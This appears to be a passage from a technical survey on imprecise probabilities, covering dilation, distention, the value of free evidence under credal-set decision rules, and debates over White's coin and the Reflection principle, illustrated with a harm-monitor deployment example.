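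By this measure, disagreement does not increase in the monitor example. The two extreme tables, x = 0 and x = 1%, differ by one percentage point in each of the four cells. They differ most on the event "harm and red, or no harm and green", which has probability 51% in one table and 49% in the other, so the diameter is 2 points. After green, they differ most on harm itself, which has probability 0 in one table and 2% in the other, so the diameter is still 2 points. The same is true after red. The reading turns a disagreement about whether harm and colour match into a disagreement about harm.

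In the auditor example, by contrast, the extreme distributions differ only in which subsystem the auditor would name in a harmful run, and the set's diameter is 1 percentage point. After either report, they give harm probabilities of 0 and 1.98%, so the diameter almost doubles. The report therefore both dilates the probability of harm and distends the set.

Stewart and Nielsen also construct distention without dilation. Their example has two distributions on four outcomes:

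| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The distance between P and Q is 0.1. Learning that the outcome is 1 or 2 raises the distance to 1/6, since P then gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and Q gives it 1/2. Learning that the outcome is 3 or 4 raises it to 3/28, or about 0.107. Yet no partition of the four outcomes dilates any event. Distention requires at least four outcomes. With three or fewer, any informative partition has a result that identifies the outcome exactly, and everyone then agrees.

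Distention doesn't depend on whether the set includes mixtures, whereas the necessary condition for dilation requires a convex set. Stewart and Nielsen prove that a partition distends a set if and only if it distends the set's convex hull, which is the set together with all mixtures of its members. They also show that distention occurs exactly when, for every result E, the set contains two distributions whose probabilities for some event, given E, differ by more than the original diameter. They admit that this condition may offer little insight into why distention occurs, and it is close to a restatement of the definition.

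In the four-outcome example, the same evidence moves P and Q farther apart on one measure of distance but closer together on another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls after both results. Stewart and Nielsen therefore urge caution in drawing general lessons from either phenomenon.

They are right that dilation does not contradict the merging theorems. A set of probabilities can dilate now and still merge in the long run, as their own examples do under suitable assumptions about later data. But their preferred measure, the diameter of the set, suits an inquiry into many questions at once, whereas a certificate concerns one specified harm. The diameter can stay constant even as disagreement moves from some other event to that harm and widens the bound on it.

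### Repeated updates and fixed points

Another way to study the long run is to treat updating as an operation on credal sets and ask what happens when it is repeated. A *fixed point* is a credal set that the operation leaves unchanged. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) proved that at least one fixed point exists if the space of outcomes is compact and the operation is continuous. For ordinary numerical outcomes, compact means closed and bounded. Continuous means that a slight change in the credal set changes the result only slightly. The theorem covers many update rules, including some unrelated to Bayes' rule.

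However, an interval can stabilize without narrowing. Suppose the changing-rate monitor shows green every time, with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 both available at each reading. The update satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Starting from exactly 1%, the interval for harm widens to 0.11% to 5.9% after ten green readings and approaches 0 to 100% as green readings continue. The interval from 0 to 100% is a fixed point, so the sequence converges, but its limit gives no information about the probability of harm.

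Caprio and colleagues also state conditions under which there is only one fixed point and every starting set converges to it. The update must be a contraction, which means that it brings any two credal sets closer together. They apply this result to credal Bayesian deep learning, a method for neural networks that Caprio, Dutta and colleagues developed in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its internal weights instead of a single value for each. The credal version starts with several priors for the weights and several likelihoods, which may stand for different network designs. It updates each extreme prior with each extreme likelihood, using an approximation because exact calculation is usually impractical. The mixtures of the results form the new credal set. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues tested the method on predicting motion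 for self-driving cars and on modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, and reported better performance than an ensemble of ordinary Bayesian neural networks.

The convergence proof for this method has a flaw. It uses the Hilbert distance, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which two distributions' relative odds differ, and relies on a lemma that updating on a shared likelihood shrinks this distance. But a shared likelihood multiplies both distributions' odds by the same amount, so the factor between them stays the same. If two engineers put the odds of harm at 1 to 99 and 2 to 98, a reading that halves one engineer's odds also halves the other's. The same property protects density-ratio sets from dilation. The lemma would also imply that a completely uninformative reading makes all distributions identical, when it changes none of them. The claims of a unique fixed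 point and of rapid convergence to it therefore do not follow for credal Bayesian deep learning, although the general existence theorem does not depend on the lemma.

The result also assumes that the same evidence arrives at every step, which Caprio and colleagues acknowledge seldom happens. They propose a pessimistic variant that gives each event the lowest probability it could have after any evidence in a chosen class. To make this work, they assume that a single piece of evidence is the worst for every event, a condition they call particularly strong. Evidence that gives harm its lowest probability gives "no harm" its highest, so the same evidence can be worst for both only if every piece in the class has the same effect.

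The paper's numerical illustration is much simpler than a neural network. It starts with three normal priors for an unknown mean, centred on 2, 3 and −2, and updates each with the same likelihood. The accompanying program reuses one sample of 50 observations for 150 rounds. The priors' parameters soon stop changing, partly because the procedure counts the same observations 150 times. Under the paper's formulas, the standard deviation of each distribution falls from about 0.14 after the first round to about 0.012 after the last, as if there had been 7,500 observations. A safety analysis that reused its test data in this way would overstate its precision.

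The way a program batches its data can also determine which model of the monitor it uses. Suppose the credal method has two extreme likelihoods, with green rates of 0.4 and 0.6 in harmful runs, and receives five greens and five reds. If it processes all ten readings together, each likelihood applies to the whole sequence, and both give a harm probability of 0.82%. If it updates after each reading and considers both likelihoods each time, the green rate can change between readings, and the upper bound on the probability of harm becomes 5.9%. The batch calculation can understate the upper bound if the program checks only the two endpoints, because a fixed green rate of 0.5 gives 1%.

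## Can it be rational to pay not to see the evidence?

Engineers may wonder whether to look at the monitor if every possible reading will widen the bound. For someone with a single precise distribution, looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers expected utility. This guarantee does not extend to credal sets. Some decision rules for credal sets recommend paying to avoid a reading, while others only permit paying. The answer also depends on whether the decision-maker fixes a plan in advance or decides again after each reading.

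### Good's theorem

The guarantee comes from I. J. Good's 1967 paper, although Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, note precursors in the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Good considers someone who must choose from a fixed list of acts and can first learn, at no cost, which result in a partition B₁, …, Bₙ has occurred. Write V(a | B) for the expected utility of act a after result B. The expected utility of an act before the evidence is the average of its expected utilities afterwards, so deciding now is worth

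the largest value, over all acts a, of p(B₁)V(a | B₁) + … + p(Bₙ)V(a | Bₙ)

Looking first lets the person choose a different act after each result, which is worth

p(B₁) × [largest V(a | B₁)] + … + p(Bₙ) × [largest V(a | Bₙ)]

To prove that looking is at least as good as not looking, let a* be the best act without the evidence. After each result, the best act is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available. Averaging over the results gives the theorem. Looking is strictly better if some result with positive probability makes another act better than a*.

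The proof assumes that the person maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and expects to do both after seeing the evidence. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that people who are uncertain how they will update can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. The evidence must also be free, meaning that seeing it does not change the value of the outcomes. In Bradley and Steele's example, a friend offers to reveal the ending of a novel. Accepting the offer costs no money but spoils the book.

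### The deployment decision

Suppose deploying the system for one run adds 1 unit of utility and harm subtracts 80. If harm has probability p, deployment has expected utility 1 − 80p, while not deploying gives 0. Deployment breaks even at p = 1/80, or 1.25%, the threshold used for the certificate.

In the monitor example, the probability of harm is exactly 1%, so deployment without a reading is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The value after a reading depends on x, the unknown probability of harm and green together:

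| x | Deploy after green | Deploy after red | Look, then choose the better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.25% | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1% | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An engineer who was sure which row was correct would have no reason to avoid the monitor, since looking is worth at least 0.2 in every row. But the best way to use the reading depends on the row. If x = 0, the engineer should deploy only on green, and if x = 1%, only on red.

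When x is unknown, a common rule is to find each act's lowest expected utility over the credal set and choose the act whose lowest value is highest. This rule is called maximizing worst-case expected utility, or Γ-maximin. Authors who count losses instead of gains call it minimax.

Without a reading, an operator who follows the rule deploys, because deployment is worth 0.2 under every distribution. After a green reading, the probability of harm could be 2%, which gives deployment a worst case of −0.6, so the operator declines and gets 0. The same happens after red. If the operator foresees this, looking is worth 0 and not looking is worth 0.2, so the operator would pay any price below 0.2 to keep the display covered.

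In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler give an example in which the rule leads to a certain loss. An event G has a probability somewhere between 10% and 90%, and someone tosses a fair coin independent of G. A bet pays $1 if the coin lands heads and G occurs, or if it lands tails and G does not. Otherwise it loses $1. The only alternative is to lose 50 cents for certain.

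Before the toss, the chance of winning is exactly 1/2 and the bet's expected value is zero, so someone following the worst-case rule would take the bet. Once they see the coin, whether it landed heads or tails, the chance of winning lies between 10% and 90%. The bet's worst case is now an expected loss of 80 cents, so they would rather give up 50 cents for certain. They would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to see how the coin landed.

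### Choosing a plan or choosing at each step

The operator who pays to keep the display covered seems to have overlooked an option, which is to look and then deploy anyway. There are four plans that do not involve chance, and each plan's value changes in a straight line with x, so its worst case is at one of the two extremes:

| Plan | Value if x = 0 | Value if x = 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
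| Deploy on either colour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deploy on green only | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Deploy on red only | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan "look, then deploy anyway" is worth 0.2 when judged in advance, the same as not looking. The operator would pay to avoid the reading only because, after seeing it, they would no longer choose to deploy under the worst-case rule.

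Teddy Seidenfeld calls the two ways of setting up the problem its normal and extensive forms. In normal form, the operator chooses one complete plan at the start, while in extensive form the operator chooses one step at a time, anticipating later choices but unable to make them in advance. With a single distribution, both forms lead to the same acts, because the best plan consists of the best act after each reading. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler warn that the two forms are not interchangeable for a credal set.

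Bradley and Steele defend choosing one step at a time by arguing that people cannot simply decide now what they will do later. They compare the problem to that of Odysseus, who would most like to stay on his ship and hear the sirens without being tied up. He knows that he would jump overboard if he were free, so he has himself tied to the mast.

They also describe the credal set as a committee. In the monitor example, suppose one engineer believes x = 0 and another believes x = 1%. By Good's theorem, each would want to look if deciding alone, and each would put the value of looking at 0.5. But the committee decides by the worst case, so both engineers know it will refuse to deploy after seeing either colour. They therefore agree that the committee should not look.

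This reasoning depends on having no control over the later decision. Engineers often have some control, because they can settle the deployment procedure before a test and make it hard to change. If the procedure is to deploy whatever colour the monitor shows, the operator loses nothing by looking at it and has no reason to pay not to.

### Rules that permit more than one act

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. After a green reading, deployment is best if x = 0 and declining is best if x = 1%, so the operator may do either. The operator may also do either after a red reading. Deployment therefore remains permissible after the reading, and declining becomes permissible when it was not before.

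Bradley and Steele analyse a closely related rule, maximality, which excludes an act only if some other act has higher expected utility under every distribution. The two rules usually permit the same acts when the set of distributions is closed and convex.

To decide whether to look, an operator who follows either rule has to evaluate a later choice that the rule leaves open. Suppose the operator can either look for free or pay 0.1 not to look and then deploy. Paying leaves the operator with 0.1 under every distribution. If x = 0, looking could be worth as little as −0.3, if the operator then deploys only on red, or as much as 0.5, if the operator deploys only on green. Bradley and Steele count one option as better than another under a given distribution only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. By this standard neither option is better, so the operator may look or pay.

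Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. For any given distribution, after each reading the rule permits the act that is best under that distribution. The highest possible value of looking under that distribution is therefore at least what Good's theorem guarantees, so paying not to look cannot have a higher value.

Even so, the rule is very permissive. If the operator can either see the reading for free or pay to avoid it, the rule allows paying up to 0.5, more than twice what deployment is worth. Paying 0.4 leaves an expected utility of −0.2, which the rule allows because careless use of the reading could lead to −0.3.

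An operator who wants a definite answer can add a tie-breaker, but some tie-breakers bring the problem back. If the operator chooses the permissible act with the best worst case, they will again decline after seeing either colour, and so would again pay up to 0.2 not to look.

Pedersen and Wheeler suggest choosing among E-admissible acts by using the least informative distribution, and say that this respects the value of free evidence. In the monitor example, whether it does depends on when the operator selects the distribution. The least informative of the original tables is the one in which harm and colour are independent (x = 0.5%). Conditioning it on either colour leaves the probability of harm at 1%, so the operator deploys. But if the operator waits until after the reading, the least informative distribution between 0 and 2% is the one closest to an even chance, 2%, so the operator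 declines. To avoid this, the operator has to choose one distribution in advance and keep to it, which amounts to acting on a precise probability.

| How the operator decides | After either colour | Payment not to look |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, one step at a time | Decline | Up to 0.2 |
| Worst case, whole plan fixed in advance | Deploy | None |
| E-admissibility | May deploy or decline | Permitted, never required |
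| E-admissibility, worst case as tie-breaker | Decline | Up to 0.2 |
| E-admissibility, independent table as tie-breaker | Deploy | None |

### Is refusing free evidence always a mistake?

According to Bradley and Steele, "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, reached similar findings about how the main rules treat free evidence in particular problems. Bradley and Steele differ from Seidenfeld more over the conclusions than over the findings. Seidenfeld regards the willingness to pay as a reason to reject the worst-case rule, not dilation. Bradley and Steele also consider it irrational to pay, since a sensible person could ignore useless evidence, so they prefer rules that merely permit paying over rules that require it.

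Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that rationality always requires accepting free evidence. They point out that the classical arguments for this requirement rest on strong assumptions about people's future preferences, beliefs and strategies. They add that even a single precise probability function can violate the principle when there are infinitely many possible results and the function is only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities need not add up over an infinite list.

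A version of Pedersen and Wheeler's example starts with a fair coin. After tails, someone picks a positive whole number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. After heads, every positive whole number is equally likely, so each one has probability zero. Learning any number therefore lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 0. A person who has to choose between an even $1 bet on heads and a certain loss of 50 cents would take the bet before learning the number and the loss afterwards. People usually respond to this case by rejecting the probability function, but to dilation by rejecting the decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler see no good reason to treat the two cases differently.

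The infinite example matters little for a practical decision with finitely many readings. The monitor example is a more direct objection to applying the worst-case rule one step at a time. The rule is meant to protect against not knowing x. But an operator who looks and then declines gets 0 under every distribution in the credal set, while one who deploys regardless gets 0.2 under every distribution, so the rule gives the worse result whatever the value of x.

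### When it is best to ignore the evidence

Looking at the evidence and then deploying anyway amounts to ignoring it. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014, first published in 2004), Grünwald and Halpern work out when ignoring evidence is the best policy by the worst-case standard. In their opening example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor does not know which. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

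Their main result assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are exact, that the credal set contains every possible dependence between outcome and evidence, and that the payoff depends only on the act and the outcome. Under these assumptions, no plan for using the evidence has a higher worst-case expected utility than the best act without it, even if the plan involves choosing at random.

The proof uses only one distribution in the set, the one under which the outcome and the evidence are independent. Under that distribution, responding to the evidence is no better than choosing acts at random, so no plan can do better than the best single act. That act has the same expected utility under every other distribution in the set, because its payoff does not depend on the evidence. Its worst-case expected utility is therefore at least as high as that of any other plan.

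The same argument covers the monitor example, even though its credal set also fixes the probability of green. More generally, if a two-colour monitor dilates an exact probability of harm and the credal set is closed and convex, then Theorem 2.1 of Seidenfeld and Wasserman implies that the set contains the independent distribution used in the proof. Ignoring the monitor is then the best plan in the worst case, as long as payoffs depend only on deployment and harm.

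If engineers know more about the dependence, whether they should ignore the evidence depends on what they know. The earlier monitor avoids dilation because green, which appears in 60% to 90% of harmful runs, is always the warning sign. The worst-case rule deploys on red and declines on green. Judged before the signal is seen, this plan is worth about 0.18 in the worst case, slightly less than the 0.2 from deploying on both colours. An operator who decides one step at a time would therefore give up about 0.02 to avoid looking, even without dilation. If green instead appears in at least 70% of harmful runs, deploying only on red is worth at least 0.26, so the monitor is worth having.

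The result also fails if the payoff depends on the reading. For example, legal liability might raise the loss from harm from 80 to 160 when an operator deploys after a red warning. If all the harmful runs are red, deploying on both colours is then worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Here the reading is not free in Good's sense either, because seeing it increases the loss from the same harm.

Grünwald and Halpern also consider giving each possible dependence a probability, so that the agent can learn from matched records of outcomes and evidence. With few records and a standard uninformative prior, learning this way can be worse than ignoring the evidence, because the agent may react to chance patterns. In one of their examples, with four records and no real dependence, it raises the expected loss by more than 10%. But when outcome and evidence are perfectly correlated, an agent who ignores the evidence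 is wrong half the time, while one who learns from the records is right. Ignoring the evidence is therefore reasonable when there are few records but becomes a poor policy as they accumulate.

Finally, they show that ignoring the evidence is reliable, meaning that the agent's expected loss equals the true expected loss. In the monitor example, deploying on 10,000 runs gains 10,000 units and the 100 harmful runs lose 8,000, so the net gain is 0.2 units per run whatever x is. This reliability applies to the average over both colours, so it does not show that the probability of harm on a green run is 1%.

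### Two games against an opponent

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain why an agent changes its mind after a reading. They imagine an opponent who picks a distribution from the credal set and gains whatever the agent loses. They use the term *time inconsistency* for cases where the best plan before the evidence differs from the best act afterwards. In their account, the two differ because they belong to different games, in which the opponent has different information.

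In one game, the opponent picks the distribution by committing to a value of x before anyone sees the evidence. The operator can then secure 0.2 against any choice by deploying on both colours. In the other game, the opponent picks x after seeing the reading. The opponent chooses x = 1% on green and x = 0 on red, which makes deployment worth −0.6 either way, so the operator should decline to deploy.

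Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best worst-case plan is an equilibrium strategy when the opponent picks before the reading, and that the best worst-case act after each reading is an equilibrium strategy when the opponent picks after seeing the reading. Either strategy is consistent if the operator keeps playing the same game. The operator becomes inconsistent by planning against an opponent who has not seen the reading and then acting against one who has. When the opponent picks after the reading, free evidence can hurt the operator because the opponent sees it too and may make better use of it.

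The game in which the opponent picks first is the better model for a monitor with fixed wiring. An opponent who could choose x after every reading would make 2% of all runs harmful, which contradicts the exact figure of 1%.

The worst case after a particular reading can still matter, because the benefits and harms may fall on different people. If x = 1%, deploying on every run gains an average of 1 on each red run and loses an average of 0.6 on each green one. A company that operates all the runs can offset the losses with the gains. But if green and red runs take place in different cities, residents of the city with the green runs may not accept losing so that others can gain.

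The two games lead to the same decisions if the credal set is *rectangular*, a condition that Grünwald and Halpern take from Epstein and Schneider. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the readings from one member and the conditional probabilities given each reading from any member, which can differ between readings. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for any rectangular set and any payoffs, conditioning on the reading and then choosing the act with the best worst case is also a best plan in advance. If every distribution in the set gives every reading a positive probability, any plan that is best in advance also remains best after the reading, so the operator never has a reason to change plans. Some sets that are not rectangular also give consistent decisions.

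The monitor's credal set is not rectangular, because no table in it gives a 2% probability of harm both after a green reading and after a red one. Adding the missing combinations would make the decisions consistent, but it would also raise the upper bound on the probability of harm to 2% before any reading. An operator who follows the worst-case rule would then never deploy.

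## Does dilation show that imprecise probabilities are irrational?

Some philosophers take dilation as a sign that credal sets are the wrong way to represent belief. They argue that a reasonable person could not become totally unsure about a fair coin just by looking at it, and so must have a single probability for everything. Roger White gave the best-known version of this argument in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" (2010). Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and a "mushy" credence is one that covers an interval.

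White argued against the view that vague evidence calls for vague beliefs. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes James Joyce's statement of this view, that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence." Elga also rejects the view, but his argument is about decisions. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that he confuses choosing a whole plan with choosing one step at a time. That reply does not apply to White's argument, which is about belief alone.

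### White's coin

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey retells the argument with Jack, who knows whether a certain proposition p is true, and Mark, who has no idea. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints over both faces. He writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He explains all this to Mark and tosses the coin, which lands with "p" facing up.

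Mark can now work out that either p is true and the coin landed heads, or p is false and it landed tails. Topey lists five claims that cannot all be correct:

- Before the toss, Mark's credence in p is the whole interval from 0 to 1.
- Before the toss, his credence in heads is exactly 1/2.
- After he sees the coin, his credence in heads equals his credence in p.
- Seeing the coin does not change his credence in p.
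- Seeing the coin does not change his credence in heads.

White assumes the claim about total ignorance of p to refute it. The credence of exactly 1/2 in heads comes from David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no direct evidence about the outcome, should adopt that chance as a credence. Mark's credences in heads and p must end up equal because he knows that either both are true or neither is. His credence in p should stay the same because the coin is equally likely to land with "p" up whether p is true or false.

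That leaves the claim that heads stays at 1/2. Let q be the probability that one member of Mark's credal set gives to p. Heads and p are independent before the toss, so this member gives the following table:

| | "p" up | "Not p" up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The probability of heads is q if "p" is up and 1 − q if "not p" is up. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, either result dilates the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The totals are exact and only the dependence is unknown, as with Walley's two coins and the monitor. The boxer and wrestler case has a similar structure.

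White finds this absurd. Mark knows that the coin is fair, and it is hard to see how the paint could give him a reason to disregard that.

### Is the visible side irrelevant to heads?

The same five claims also conflict when Mark's credence in p is precise, unless it is 1/2. Suppose he is 90% sure of p. When he sees "p" facing up, Bayes' rule raises his credence in heads to 90%. If Jack did this with 100 propositions of which 90 were true, about 50 coins should land with "p" up, 45 of them heads and 5 tails. So a painted side can be good evidence about how a fair coin landed, and the Principal Principle then no longer requires Mark's credence in heads to stay at 1/2.

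Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that intuition is a poor guide to the coin case because it also fails in matching cases with precise credences. Learning that two unrelated propositions are either both true or both false has surprising effects on anyone's beliefs. This weakens the intuition that looking at the coin could not matter. But someone with a precise credence of 90% in p moves to 90% in heads after one result and 10% after the other, and these average to 1/2. Dilation widens the interval in the same way after either result, and White's more formal argument is about this feature.

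If looking at the coin could never change either credence, Mark would also have to give probability 1/2 to every proposition he knew nothing about. Suppose a ball is red, white or black, he has no evidence about which, and Jack prepares a coin for each colour. Mark would then have to give each colour a probability of 1/2, but these add up to 3/2, and the probabilities of the three colours must add up to 1.

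Pedersen and Wheeler attribute the apparent absurdity to a confusion about independence. They say that the most sensational examples of dilation, including White's, seem to involve independent events that mysteriously affect each other, but that each example is equivocal about whether the events are independent. White's table supports this. In every member of the credal set, p is independent of heads and of which side is up, but heads and the visible side are independent only in the member with q = 1/2. Someone who thinks of a fair coin as independent of everything will easily overlook this.

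Credal sets make such slips easier because, as with the density-ratio set, one event can be irrelevant to another even though the two are dependent under some distribution in the set. A third notion is *epistemic independence*, which means that each event is irrelevant to the other.

This requires more than irrelevance, because one thing can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true. Suppose a monitor shows green exactly half the time and red otherwise. The probability of harm is between 0.5% and 1.5% after either colour, but the two values may differ. The colour is irrelevant to harm, because the interval is 0.5% to 1.5% with or without a reading. But harm is relevant to the colour, because learning that harm occurred widens the probability of green from exactly 50% to between 25% and 75%.

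This explains where the dilation comes from, but White can accept the explanation. His formal argument relies only on the fact that Mark can foresee the wider interval, not on heads being independent of the visible side. Mark can foresee it however well he understands independence.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on which credal states are reasonable, could avoid or reduce dilation. In White's case, however, the wider interval is easy to defend. Once the coin lands with "p" up, it landed heads exactly if p is true. Mark had no evidence about p before the toss and has gained none since. If he kept the probability of heads at 1/2, he would have to give p a probability of 1/2 as well, without any evidence for doing so.

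White's intuition is hardest to resist when there are many coins. Suppose Jack repeats the procedure with 1,000 coins and 1,000 unrelated propositions, none of which Mark knows to be true or false. Before looking, Mark can be about 99.9% sure that between 450 and 550 coins landed heads. After he reads the visible sides, this probability dilates to the whole interval from 0 to 1, because the true propositions might be exactly the ones whose coins show "p", in which case every coin landed heads. Yet if he ignored the writing and guessed "between 450 and 550", he would have about a 99.9% chance of being right, whichever propositions were true.

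A defender of the wide interval can accept that this is a good policy for guessing. But the 99.9% is an average over all the patterns of writing that Jack's tosses might have produced, so the guess need not have a 99.9% chance of being right given the pattern Mark actually sees. Someone who knew whether each proposition was true could count the heads exactly from the same pattern, and might find 700. Mark's reason to stick with the guess is therefore the same as the operator's reason to deploy on either colour in the monitor example. It supports a plan he could have chosen before looking, but it doesn't give him a precise probability afterwards.

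### The Reflection principle

White's formal argument relies on a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write C(A) for a person's present credence in A and C⁺(A) for their credence at some later time. The Reflection principle is

C(A | C⁺(A) = r) = r

A person who is certain of having credence r in A tomorrow should therefore have credence r in A today. Exceptions include people who expect to forget something or to be drunk. Topey points out that Mark is not an exception, since Mark expects only to learn something and to respond rationally.

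For a person with one distribution who updates by Bayes' rule on a partition, Reflection follows from the averaging law, since an average of values that are all r is r. With a credal set, "credence in A" could mean several things, and each gives a different version of the principle:

| Version | What it requires | Is it compatible with dilation? |
|---|---|---|
| Same interval | If every result would give the same interval, have that interval now | No, if the later intervals are equal |
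| Each bound in range | Each bound now lies between its smallest and largest possible later values | Not with strict dilation |
| Whole interval in range | The interval now lies between the smallest later lower bound and the largest later upper bound | Yes |
| Each member | Every distribution's present probability is the average of its later ones | Yes |
| Same credal set | If every result would give the same credal set, have that set now | Yes |

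White uses the same-interval version. Mark knows that his probability for heads will be the interval from 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so it should be that interval before the toss. But this contradicts the exact 1/2 that everyone accepts for a fair coin.

Under the generalized Bayes rule, the averaging law guarantees the version that keeps the whole interval in range. Dempster's rule violates that version in the auditor example, so the version distinguishes sure loss from dilation. No comparable law guarantees either of the versions that dilation violates.

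Topey says that any imprecision in Mark's credence in p leads to the same trouble. This is true of intervals centred on 1/2, which are the natural ones for someone with no evidence either way. If Mark's credence in p spans 0.4 to 0.6, so does his credence in heads after either result. But if his credence in p spans 0.7 to 0.9, his credence in heads moves to 0.7 to 0.9 when "p" is up and to 0.1 to 0.3 when "not p" is up. In that case there is no dilation, and none of the versions in the table is violated.

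Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, looks for a version of the principle that suits credal sets. He starts from the intuition that rational people value evidence, which Good's theorem captures only for precise credences. He suggests restating it as the claim that rational people defer to their better-informed selves, and shows that those with imprecise credences do so under two principles of deference. A critic can answer that someone who dilates satisfies these principles only because they are weaker than the one White had in mind. The dispute then depends on which version has independent support.

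### Are the two wide intervals the same belief?

Joyce replied to White in the same year. He accepted that heads dilates whichever side lands up, but he denied that Mark can foresee his new state of belief, because the two results would lead to different states. He called these states "complementary". If "p" is up, the members of the credal set that gave p a high probability now give heads a high probability, and if "not p" is up, the members that gave p a low probability do. The interval is the same in both cases, but the credal sets are different, so Reflection does not apply.

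Topey agrees that the sets differ. Every member of one gives heads and p the same probability, while every member of the other gives them probabilities that add up to 1. But he objects that the sets differ in how heads relates to p, not in Mark's credence in heads. If any difference between two future states blocked Reflection, the principle would apply only to people who already knew everything about their future beliefs. The table's same-credal-set version has this defect, because a person always has different credal sets after different results, each giving probability 1 to the result that occurred.

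To show that such differences don't matter, Topey describes a case with precise credences. Mark can't remember who came to his birthday party. He assigns a probability of 0.3 to Amanda having come, and 0.7 each to Becky and Carl. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Conditioning on either statement raises Amanda's probability to 1/2. The two statements would leave Mark with different beliefs about Becky and Carl, but Topey thinks it is clear that Mark should raise Amanda's probability to 1/2 today.

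The calculation makes a mistake like the one in the three prisoners puzzle. Mark will learn that Jill's statement is true and also that she chose to make it, but the calculation leaves out her choice. Suppose the guests came independently, and Jill chooses at random if both statements are true. Her promise alone raises Amanda's probability to about 0.43, because it rules out the cases where neither statement is true. Amanda's probability then stays at 0.43 whichever statement Jill makes.

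Even a better example than Topey's would not carry over to intervals. If A would have the same precise probability after every result, the averaging law requires its present probability to be the same, so nobody has to decide which differences between the future states are relevant. But in a credal set the law applies to each member separately, and the members that assign heads a probability of 1 after one result assign it 0 after the other.

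Topey has another argument, which doesn't depend on the party. Suppose, as Joyce says, that Mark's credence in heads would differ between the two results. His credence in heads equals his credence in p if the result is "p", and his credence in "not p" if the result is "not p". The toss doesn't change his credence in p or in "not p", so the two must have differed before the toss. But his evidence for both was the same, since he had none for either.

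The argument shows that Joyce must be careful about what he calls a credence. If Mark's credence in heads is an interval, it is the same after either result, and Joyce must reject the same-interval version of Reflection outright. If it is the full pattern of probabilities across the members, then p and "not p" have different credences, because a member that gives one of them 0.8 gives the other 0.2. This difference is less worrying than it sounds, because Mark's equal evidence requires that swapping p and "not p" leave his credal set unchanged, and the set of all values of q from 0 to 1 meets that requirement.

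Sarah Moss proposes more generally that rationality imposes global constraints on credal sets, which apply to a set as a whole and need not hold for each of its members. Symmetry between p and "not p" is an example. If every member had to be symmetric, each would give p a probability of 1/2, and Mark would have a precise credence. If only the set as a whole has to be symmetric, it can still span the whole interval.

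Global constraints do not settle the argument about Reflection, however. The requirement that each bound stay within the range of its later values is also a constraint on the whole set, and a follower of White could adopt it. Defenders of credal sets still need a reason to prefer a constraint that permits dilation. The best available reason is that the averaging law supports only the weaker versions of Reflection.

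### Belief without a history

Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that people form today's beliefs by updating yesterday's. In his view, a person's credences at any moment depend only on their total evidence at that moment and on a fundamental prior set of credences. Every probability is then conditional, and none belongs to a particular time.

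For the coin, this means that heads has a probability of exactly 1/2 given that the coin is fair, and a probability interval from 0 to 1 given that the coin is fair and landed with "p" up. These probabilities answer two different questions. The toss does not turn a precise belief of Mark's into an imprecise one, so there is less reason to feel that he has lost something he knew. Fischer claims that this greatly reduces the intuitive appeal of examples like White's.

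But if the prior set and the method of conditioning are unchanged, so are all the intervals. White can restate his complaint without mentioning time: the interval for heads is wider given each possible result than it is given no result. Mark also still has to decide whether to look at the coin, and under some decision rules he should pay not to look. Fischer's proposal changes how we should regard the wider interval, but it doesn't change those decisions.

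### A dilemma from adding coins

Theorem 2.4 of Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 paper shows that examples like White's are always available, which answers the objection that his is too contrived to matter. Technicalities aside, if a credal set is imprecise about any event, and we can always add fair coin flips that are independent of everything else, then some event in the enlarged model dilates. So we must either accept dilation or insist on precise probabilities throughout.

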